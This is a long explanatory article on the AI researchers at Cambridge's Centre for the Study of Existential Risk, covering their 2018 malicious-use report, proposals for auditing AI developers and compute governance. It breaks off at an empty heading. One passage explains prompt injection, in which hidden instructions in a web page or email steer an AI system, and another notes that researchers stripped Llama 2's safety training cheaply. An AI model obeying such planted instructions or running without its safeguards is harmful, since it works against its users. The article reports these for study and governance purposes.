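# AI risk and governance researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

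## The centre and the careers of its AI researchers

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), part of the University of Cambridge, studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. Price was then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. Rees, the Astronomer Royal at the time and a former president of the Royal Society, had already written a popular book on the subject, *Our Final Century*. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later became an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Rees and Tallinn still sat on CSER's advisory board in January 2025.

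In a progress report from around the start of 2020, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described its subject as risks that could lead to civilisational collapse or human extinction. By this definition, a disaster that destroyed states, food systems and trade but left survivors would count as existential, so a technology could fall within the centre's remit without being able to kill everyone. This leaves room for research on how people might misuse AI or how AI might raise the chance of war, as well as the more familiar worry that people could lose control of an AI system altogether.

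AI is one of four research areas in that report, alongside biological catastrophe, extreme environmental risk and "managing extreme technological risks", which deals with dangerous technologies in general. The centre also set itself three aims: to study existential risk, to work with others on strategies for reducing it, and to build a community of academics, technologists and policymakers who work on it. The second aim partly explains why so much of the AI researchers' writing is advice to governments and companies.

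### How the Cambridge centres fit together

CSER's interest in AI soon led to a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). It began with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, according to the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, helped to develop CFI in 2015 and 2016, with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley as partners. CFI works only on AI and covers its opportunities as well as its dangers.

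The two centres jointly run a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. According to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, the programme covers the global risks and governance of advanced AI. Governance here means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use the technology.

Since 2023, the Institute for Technology and Humanity has housed CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The Institute's directory lists the staff of all three. The philosopher Stephen Cave is co-director of the Institute and academic director of CFI.

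This arrangement makes it hard to work out who belongs to CSER. Researchers hold posts in one centre and fellowships in another, and they sign papers with whichever affiliation suits the project. In September 2024, Haydn Belfield gave CFI as his only affiliation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) and thanked colleagues at both centres. Four months later, CSER still counted him among its full-time staff. A paper that carries only CFI's name may therefore be the work of someone CSER employs, so it makes little sense to judge Cambridge's work on AI risk by the affiliations on its papers.

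### Who has run CSER

Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding executive director and later returned to the job temporarily. The OECD's AI policy site, in its profile *Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh*, lists him as both founding executive director and "Interim Executive Director", and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's 2023 announcement of its next director, *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*, calls him "our Interim Director". Catherine Rhodes, now a research affiliate, was also executive director. The years of her tenure are unclear, but it most likely fell between his two terms.

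Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University in New York, became director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in July 2023. The centre had announced his appointment that May in *CSER new Director* (2023). He had directed a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats and written a book on American state secrecy. His appointment freed Ó hÉigeartaigh to spend more time on AI governance and safety.

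The current director is S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change, collective action and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She arrived from the University of Helsinki in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* profile. A university news item still described her as the new director in May 2026, and the institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae* page listed her as director in June 2026. Before her appointment, CSER had listed her as a research affiliate, and she had written a chapter on machine learning and nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin, one of the centre's AI researchers, for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

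### The researchers

| Person | Posts at CSER, CFI or AI:FAR | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Founding executive director of CSER; interim director until July 2023; programme director of AI:FAR | Associate director and programme director, CFI (May 2026) |
| Catherine Rhodes | Executive director of CSER (years unclear) | Research affiliate, CSER (January 2025) |
| Shahar Avin | Senior research associate, CSER (in post January 2025) | Assistant research professor, CSER (May 2026) |
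| Haydn Belfield | Academic project manager, CSER, from January 2017; research fellow, CFI | University of Cambridge (February 2025); unclear since |
| S. J. Beard | Academic programme manager and senior research associate, CSER (in post January 2025) | Research affiliate, Institute for Technology and Humanity (May 2026) |
| Jess Whittlestone | Senior research fellow and deputy director, AI:FAR (left by January 2025) | Head of AI policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience (undated) |
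| Matthijs Maas | Research associate, CSER (left by January 2025) | Research affiliate, CSER (January 2025) |
| John Burden | Senior research associate, CSER (left by January 2025) | Unclear |

**Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh** came to Cambridge from Oxford. He managed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology from 2011 to 2014, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the OECD site, he also led research programmes until 2015 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early home of research on existential risk. CSER dates from 2012, so he seems to have spent some years building it up while still working at Oxford. He shaped its research plan with Price, Rees and Tallinn, raised the money and hired the first researchers. In 2015 he also helped to set up a smaller Cambridge–Oxford venture, the Strategic AI Research Centre.

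CSER said in 2023 that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay on after Connelly's arrival, but by January 2025 its staff page listed him among its alumni, with AI:FAR as his current post. In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* directory listed him as associate director and programme director at CFI. The change was small, since AI:FAR belongs to both centres. His recent writing concerns foresight, the governance of frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) and relations between the United States and China. He also advises the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, according to AI:FAR's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*.

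**Shahar Avin** is the only one of the four who clearly still works at CSER. He wrote his doctoral thesis, in Cambridge's department of history and philosophy of science, on how governments should allocate public money among research projects. He has also worked as a software engineer at a large company and at start-ups. According to his CSER profile, he studies how to implement measures against risk when uncertainty is high and the parties' interests conflict. His methods include agent-based modelling, in which a researcher programs many simple simulated actors to follow rules and observes what happens when they interact.

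Avin was a lead author of two of the best-known reports to involve CSER, a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI and a 2020 report on making AI developers' claims checkable. He was a senior research associate in January 2025 and was listed as an assistant research professor in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* list of May 2026. Several researchers at CFI have the same title, so the change may reflect a new grading of research posts rather than a different job.

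**Haydn Belfield** worked in politics before joining the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In an interview with the centre, he traced his interest in existential risk to a copy of Rees's book that his parents gave him for Christmas in 2003. He read philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to decide how to help others, when it was still in a basement under an estate agent's office. He then worked in Parliament for several Labour MPs and on a series of campaigns, most of which Labour lost. In 2016, at Oxford's Global Priorities Project, he helped write a report on existential risk and diplomacy for the Finnish government. That year, CSER was advertising for someone with experience of policy, fundraising and research.

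According to his University of Oxford profile, Haydn Belfield started as the centre's academic project manager in January 2017, and the centre tripled in size during his time there. While in the job, he began an Oxford doctorate on why some arms control regimes succeed and others fail, and on what lessons the nuclear, biological and cyber cases hold for governing AI internationally. The thesis helps to explain his later proposals on computing power, which borrow heavily from the institutions that govern nuclear energy.

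Belfield's policy work also extends beyond computing power. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo with thirty authors of whom he was one of the main ones, examines the government summits on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Velasco and colleagues worried that the summits relied too much on each host's ability to improvise, and that they would lose focus as more countries and topics were added. They proposed splitting each summit in two. A core group of countries with advanced AI industries, together with the leading companies, would discuss the governance of the most capable systems, while a wider group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. A small team would continue from one host to the next, and past, present and future hosts would plan the agenda together. A drawback is that most countries would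 be excluded from the core group's discussions of the gravest risks. The memo notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation, so it is weak evidence of Belfield's own views on any single point.

That memo, first published in February 2025, gives Belfield's affiliation as the University of Cambridge. Later evidence is weaker. The University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield* profile still listed him as a research fellow at CFI in July 2025, but it mentions his "past six years" at CSER, which suggests the text was written in about 2023. The Institute's May 2026 staff list does not include him. The CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* page still listed him as academic project manager in August 2026, but it also listed John Burden as a senior research associate, more than a year after CSER had moved Burden to its alumni. The Institute's list is better evidence,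 and it suggests that Belfield had left the Cambridge staff by spring 2026, though it is unclear where he went.

**S. J. Beard** is a moral philosopher, and AI has been a smaller part of their work than of the other three's. Beard took a doctorate at the London School of Economics and then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute on population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people. At CSER, according to The Conversation's *S. J. Beard* profile, they looked for sounder methods of assessing global risks and for alternatives to cost-benefit analysis that could account for future generations. The same problems of method arise in estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is and in deciding how much society should spend to avoid one.

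Beard was academic programme manager and senior research associate at CSER, and was on its staff in January 2025. By May 2026 they had a looser connection, as a research affiliate of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and were also a senior fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, according to the Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard* biography. Beard also teaches AI strategy with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, so their work has lately moved closer to AI. Polity published their book *Existential Hope* in autumn 2025.

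### Whittlestone, Maas and Burden

Three other AI researchers had left the centre's staff by January 2025. Jess Whittlestone was a senior research fellow and deputy director of AI:FAR, and went on to head AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Whittlestone is also an affiliate of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. GovAI's profile of Whittlestone features two papers that show Whittlestone's main line of work, one on how governments should regulate frontier AI and the other on how to test models for capabilities that could do extreme harm.

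Matthijs Maas, who works on international AI governance, was a research associate at CSER and kept an affiliation after leaving. Belfield's 2024 paper draws on a 2023 literature review of international AI institutions by Maas and J. J. Villalobos. John Burden was a senior research associate, as were Avin and Beard.

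## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI, and how such forecasts are judged

CSER divides the catastrophic dangers of advanced AI into accidents (safety) and misuse (security). Its best-known work on misuse is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report of about a hundred pages from February 2018. In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked how people might deliberately use AI to harm others, and how researchers and governments could forecast, prevent or limit the damage. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, so the term covers repressive governments as well as thieves.

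The report has 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins's *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (2018). The title page lists them in order of contribution. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is first, Avin is second, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Beard and Belfield are sixteenth to eighteenth, so Avin contributed the most of the Cambridge authors. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at the AI company OpenAI, were also co-authors.

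The report grew out of a two-day workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford in February 2017. Specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics opened with talks meant to highlight neglected risks. Participants then split into groups to discuss threats and, later, defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to all attendees and other specialists. The participant list includes Ó hÉigeartaigh and Tallinn but not Belfield or Beard, who presumably joined at the writing stage.

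Brundage and colleagues considered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They left out both indirect harms such as mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. In the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a longer horizon, "the next five to ten years". The difference affects how the forecasts are judged, because five years ended in February 2023 and ten years will end in February 2028.

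### From the properties of AI to the threats

The argument starts from six properties of AI. The technology is dual-use, meaning that the same capability can serve good or harmful ends. A trained system is often efficient, doing a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, doing it many more times with more computing power or more copies. It may outperform any human. It can keep the person behind an act anonymous and psychologically distant from the victim. New methods spread fast, because researchers publish their papers and code and others often reproduce an algorithm within weeks. Finally, AI systems have unsolved weaknesses, such as a tendency to misclassify images slightly altered to cause the error.

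*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted three changes from these properties, one of which was that existing threats would expand. Its main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies one person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better than sending the same message to thousands of people, but it takes skilled labour, so criminals save it for valuable targets. If AI does the research and the writing, more people can attempt it, more often, against less valuable targets. Anonymity and distance might also lead some people to attack who would otherwise have held back.

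New threats would also appear, some from AI doing what people cannot, such as steering every drone in a swarm, and others from weaknesses in the AI that defenders use. If many vehicles or robots run the same model, a single trick could make all of them fail at once.

The third change was in the typical character of attacks. Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each, and automation makes it easier to do both. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. Most of their reasoning holds up, but they predicted the direction of these changes and not how fast they would happen. The forecast also depends on defences failing to keep pace, and the authors declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would win in the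 long run.

They applied this reasoning to digital, physical and political security, and wrote short fictional scenarios for each. In one digital scenario, criminals target the administrator of a security robot. They use AI to work out from her online profile that she likes model trains, then steal her password through an advertisement for them. In the physical scenario, a cleaning robot of a common make joins a ministry's own robots in Berlin and kills the finance minister with a bomb. Investigators trace the robot to a shop where the buyer paid in cash. In the political scenario, the state is the attacker. A prediction system flags a man as a threat after he writes angry posts about corruption and plans a protest, and a policeman comes to his workplace.

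The authors offered these stories as illustrations and said that some might never become possible. They had fewer real examples. Security researchers had built a system that wrote tempting, personalised messages on Twitter, but the authors knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack by criminals or states. Islamic State had used drones as weapons, but people piloted them. "Deepfakes", videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's, spread online only in late 2017, while the authors were still writing.

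### The recommendations and the dispute over openness

The report makes four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and limit malicious uses.
2. AI researchers and engineers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should borrow good practice from disciplines with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. The main example is red teaming, in which specialists attack a system in order to find its weaknesses.
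4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society, businesses, ethicists and the general public.

The first two recommendations addressed a worry from the workshop that officials who did not understand the technology might write bad rules, and that researchers might keep quiet to protect their field's reputation, leaving the officials no better informed.

The more contentious idea was among the topics for more research, where Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication. They suggested assessing the risks of some work before publishing it, sharing sensitive results only with trusted organisations, and offering "central access", which lets customers use a system through its owner's service without obtaining the system itself. There was a precedent in computer security, where researchers often keep quiet about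 a flaw until the software's maker has had time to fix it.

The case against restriction is that openness lets scientists check and build on one another's work, and that secrecy favours the large companies that already hold the technology. Brundage and colleagues conceded much of this. They asked anyone who withheld research to explain why publicly, and warned companies not to use fear of misuse as an excuse to protect a commercial advantage. They also doubted that restricting code would be enough, because well-resourced attackers could steal it.

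OpenAI put the idea into practice a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It then published larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Two of the report's authors, Clark and Brundage, worked at OpenAI during this first prominent trial of their suggestion, Clark as policy director. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of hampering academics who wanted to study the model. When the company released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could equally mean that the precaution had worked or that it had been unnecessary.

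Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced the dispute to several disagreements. People differ over how much harm misuse would do, how much harm secrecy would do (for instance by shutting people out of the field), and whether withholding research prevents misuse at all. They also differ over whether far more dangerous systems are coming. Someone who expects such systems could think GPT-2 harmless and still approve of its staged release as practice for releasing a dangerous model. Central access has lasted best of the 2018 proposals. Most leading models now reach the public that way, for both commercial and security reasons, but it does not restrict the capable models that other developers let anyone download.

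### How the forecasts have fared

Brundage and colleagues attached no probabilities to their forecasts, so the only available test is whether something of the predicted kind happened, and when.

The political forecasts are the best supported. The report predicted realistic fake videos of state leaders, and these now exist. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), 58 of the 112 cases misrepresented prominent politicians, most often through AI-generated video or audio of invented policy announcements or incidents. These figures show what people make and circulate, but not whether the fakes changed many minds, which is the most disputed question in misinformation research.

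The forecast about AI persuasion came true later. Early systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and strong evidence that AI can beat skilled persuaders dates from well after 2023. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. AI shifted opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary members of the public, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human,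 depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage to the amount of information it could supply, whereas the 2018 report had put great weight on targeting, with AI choosing the right message and moment for each person. AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours training against it. These results support the 2018 report's argument about efficiency more than its argument about targeting.

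In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But participants in such experiments have agreed to read and respond, and a propagandist's audience may do neither. So AI has become very persuasive, but these experiments give much less support to the fear of secret mass manipulation described in the 2018 report.

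They also predicted that it would be harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives some reason for hope, since telling users that a chatbot was designed to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested. However, the estimated reduction was small, and a malicious operator has no reason to tell users the chatbot's purpose.

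The authors correctly forecast two kinds of development in digital security. They expected AI to do some of attackers' work. In February 2024, a year after the five-year forecast period ended, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used language models for tasks such as researching targets, writing code and drafting phishing messages. The authors also warned that attackers would exploit the AI systems of the organisations they attacked. A well-established way to do this now is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads. The authors listed weaknesses such as altered images and corrupted training data, but not prompt injection, so they foresaw the kind of problem but not its most common form. Neither development shows how much more damage attackers do as a result.

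The forecast about physical attacks has been the least accurate. Cheap drones have become common weapons, as the report predicted, but states have led the move towards autonomy, and people still pilot most of the drones that armed groups use. There appears to be no well-documented case of terrorists sending an autonomous robot to find and kill a chosen person. The forecast was therefore wrong on the five-year horizon, but on Ó hÉigeartaigh's longer one it could still come true by 2028. This verdict is less certain than the others because such an attack could escape public notice.

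### Beard on how to estimate risk

The report is hard to score, partly because of how its authors produced it. One of them, Simon Beard, has studied that problem directly. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. It rated ten methods of estimating such probabilities for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness to decision-makers.

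| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general principles, such as our likely place in the span of human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models | Extrapolate from past events or multiply the chances of each step in a chain | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Work back from a failure through the combinations of causes that could produce it | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
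| Bayesian networks | Link causes by conditional probabilities and update them with new evidence | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Extend existing models, for example of the climate, to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Ask one expert | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Combine the answers of many experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
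| Weighted opinion | Count some experts more, for example those with better records | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Train or question experts carefully, or let them compare reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method was best on every criterion, and the better ones tended to be harder to use. Numerical estimates were not necessarily objective. Two sets of researchers applied the same simple model to the risk of laboratory influenza research starting a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

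About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Beard and colleagues accepted the use of expert judgement, which is common in many sciences when data are scarce, but complained that researchers used it carelessly. Experts tend to be overconfident and to favour evidence for what they already believe, and the problem gets worse when their names are attached to a figure. Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if people judge independently, and the experts in a small field often know one another and answer surveys at the same conferences. Few experts had trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty, though a few hours' practice with free tools would have helped.

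For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended a more structured approach. In the Delphi technique, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately. A facilitator then sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons. Those with extreme views must justify them, and everyone may revise their answers. The method has faults, including pressure to agree and bias in the choice of experts, but it makes experts explain their reasoning and shows how far they disagree.

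By that standard, the 2017 workshop was a good way to collect ideas but a poor way to estimate how likely they were. The organisers brought together people from many fields and circulated a draft for comment, but participants talked face to face, and they voted on countermeasures rather than on the likelihood of attacks. The report also says that its authors disagreed on many points but doesn't show how widely they differed on each forecast. Even a better procedure might not have made a five-year forecast reliable. Beard and colleagues noted that "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, became much less accurate when looking more than 12 months ahead. The report's strength is that it set out its reasoning step by step, so later readers can see which steps failed.

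Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that better estimates would need large investments, since rigorous methods are harder to use, and that researchers should design their estimates to help people make decisions. According to a summary in a forum post of the same title, Beard and colleagues accepted that trade-off but answered that the field could easily improve on both rigour and accessibility. They had some grounds for this, because stating assumptions and degree of confidence takes very little effort.

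In 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox held that nobody could set priorities among existential risks, or trade one off against another, without putting numbers on them. Beard's recent work is less about measurement. Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, described Beard's decade at CSER as an inquiry more into the thinking that led humanity into danger than into the science of risk, and *Existential Hope* continues that inquiry. In *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, a Foresight Institute podcast about the book's themes, Beard discussed moving from preventing the end of the world to building a future worth living in, why it might be dangerous to aim for a final, "happy ever after" state, and whether a person's own sense of the right thing to do could be a good enough guide without a perfect model of where the world should end up.

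## Proposals for checking AI developers and controlling computing power

Two years after the report on malicious use, several of its authors turned from studying attackers to studying the organisations that build AI. More than 80 of these organisations had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had little means of checking whether a company kept to them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten ways to make this easier to check. Avin and Belfield were two of the five lead authors, who contributed equally, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the other 54.

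Their central idea is the verifiable claim, a statement precise enough for outsiders to check against evidence. "An outside team attacked this system for two weeks, and here is what it found" qualifies, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check. Brundage and colleagues compared the problem to air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions behind it, not the manufacturer's advertising. Developers might benefit too, since a company that can confirm its rivals are testing properly has less reason to cut corners.

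| Group | Mechanism | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | An independent body checks a developer's claims, using confidential information |
| Institutions | Red teaming | Developers run the mock attacks that the 2018 report recommended, and share their methods |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers pay outsiders who find and report flaws |
| Institutions | Incident sharing | Developers disclose cases where a system caused harm or could have done |
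| Software | Audit trails | Developers keep records of how they built, tested and used a system |
| Software | Interpretability | Researchers find ways to explain a system's outputs |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers train models while limiting access to personal data |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Chips have built-in protection for data and models |
| Hardware | Precise compute measurement | A laboratory accounts in detail for the computing power one project used |
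| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Governments fund enough of it for universities to test companies' claims |

The mechanisms can work together in an audit. For example, a company might say that its software for reading medical scans works equally well for men and women. It cannot publish the scans, because they are patients' records, and it does not want to publish the model. An auditor with confidential access could examine the test results, find out where the data came from and announce whether the claim holds, without releasing the material. This works only if the company has kept an audit trail. The auditor could also check the quality of the company's red teaming.

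It is hard to decide who should audit AI developers and who should pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues described four possible arrangements: an independent body with government power to punish, government agencies alone, private specialists, or a company's own auditors, who would publish some of their results. They recommended a task force to study these options rather than choosing one. To keep auditors honest, they suggested relying on professional reputation, as in financial accounting, and perhaps on licensing. Accounting is a mixed precedent, since Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts despite having a good reputation.

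The other institutional mechanisms also depend on incentives. A company that discloses an accident bears the embarrassment alone while its competitors learn from it, so one proposal is for a trusted third party to collect reports and anonymize them. Bounties reward outsiders for finding flaws, but there may be too few skilled people to provide much assurance, and some flaws have no ready fix.

In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) condensed and updated these proposals for *Science*. They dropped the three hardware mechanisms and grouped the rest by who has to act. Red teaming, audit trails, interpretability and privacy methods improve a developer's own practice, while audits, bounties and incident sharing encourage outsiders to examine developers and tell users what they find. They could also point to early trials, such as Twitter's offer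 in July 2021 to pay researchers who found bias in its image-cropping software.

In the article, Avin and colleagues also put more weight on enforcement, arguing that an audit creates trust only if people trust the auditor and failing it has meaningful consequences. These demanding conditions were slow to be met. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* was still making the case for outside experts to verify leading developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information.

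### Why computing power is easier to control

A government needs leverage over companies to get them to accept audits. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) considered whether compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, could provide it. Belfield and Avin were among the paper's 19 authors, and Belfield was one of its three corresponding authors.

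They argued that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, for four reasons:

- **It is detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023.
- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.
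- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Few firms make it.** One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips.

These properties could help governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules. The possible measures ranged from requiring cloud companies to report large training runs to building chips that would start a risky run only after several parties had approved it. The authors disagreed about which of these measures, if any, were desirable.

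They warned that monitoring could expose private activity and commercial secrets, and that control over compute could help governments suppress dissent or help large companies shape regulation in their favour. Compute controls would also miss some risks. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, so a dangerous biological model might need little compute too. Other researchers had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat model with one chip and $200.

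Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted to limit controls to industrial-scale AI computing and to harms too serious to remedy afterwards. They called for privacy protections, legal safeguards and a review of the rules at least once a year. Sparing ordinary users from these controls looks feasible, since by their estimate fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

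### Belfield's four institutions

In a paper written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Belfield turned this analysis into a plan for four institutions. The main reason for companies and countries to join each one would be access to advanced chips.

The plan starts with domestic rules for any company whose training run exceeds a set amount of compute. At first the company would only have to notify the government. Later it might need an approved risk assessment before training and permission before release, while data-centre operators would have to let inspectors in and report how customers used their chips. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate enough chips for a large run.

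An International AI Agency would then make national rules consistent. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of the technology. Belfield expected it to grow out of cooperation between government AI safety institutes and the international AI summits. Under the third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency judged compliant. Countries could not easily avoid this restriction by stockpiling chips, because chips fall behind the state of the art within a few years.

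The last proposal is a project led by the United States, in which allied governments and companies would share the cost of the largest training runs. The project would receive each new generation of chips before licensed companies did, perhaps with exclusive rights for a time, so companies that stayed outside it would fall behind. Allies would contribute money, energy, talent and their part of the chip supply chain in return for access, though the United States would probably make the final decisions.

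Belfield compared this project with a purely private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranked it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and his case for ranking it first in preventing misuse is open to doubt. The project could reduce the number of leading developers from perhaps four to one, the kind of concentration he and his co-authors had warned about months earlier. He answered that rising costs were already concentrating the industry, and that several governments and companies would watch one another more closely than a secret national project would allow. The plan would also exclude China, which makes it relevant to the dispute over whether AI development is a race.

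### What a compute threshold catches

The plan depends on where governments set the threshold. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Belfield took this as the emerging standard. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

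| Training run | Compute in FLOP | Size relative to 10²⁶ | Compute for equal ability after a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 × 10²¹ | 1/50,000 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/5 | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| A run at the threshold | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁵ |
| Possible run by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. That is about 13 doublings, which would take between six and seven years at the rate Sastry and colleagues reported for the largest models since 2010 (one doubling roughly every six months), so the forecast follows the past trend. A training run of this size would need tens of millions of the chips that were standard in 2024 and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

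If better methods made training ten times more efficient, a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP using only 10²⁵, and would not have to report it under the American rule. The government would have to cut its threshold to 10²⁵ to keep covering models of that ability. Leading developers would probably use the efficiency gain to train still more powerful models.

Belfield wanted the threshold to rise over time so that it covered only the few largest training runs. That makes sense if the main danger comes from whichever model is most advanced. It makes less sense if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone design a pathogen, because models that reach that level get cheaper to train every year. Compute rules can help governments see a new danger early, but they cannot contain it indefinitely. Sastry and colleagues accepted this and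 suggested using the most powerful models to build defences before the same abilities spread.

Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for a training run at the 10²⁶ threshold would cost at least $100 million. Their assumptions imply about $520 million for such a run, and about $100 million for one the size of GPT-4. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers the price of using a model to reach the score, not the compute needed to train one, so it does not show how fast a training threshold becomes outdated.

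### The nuclear comparison

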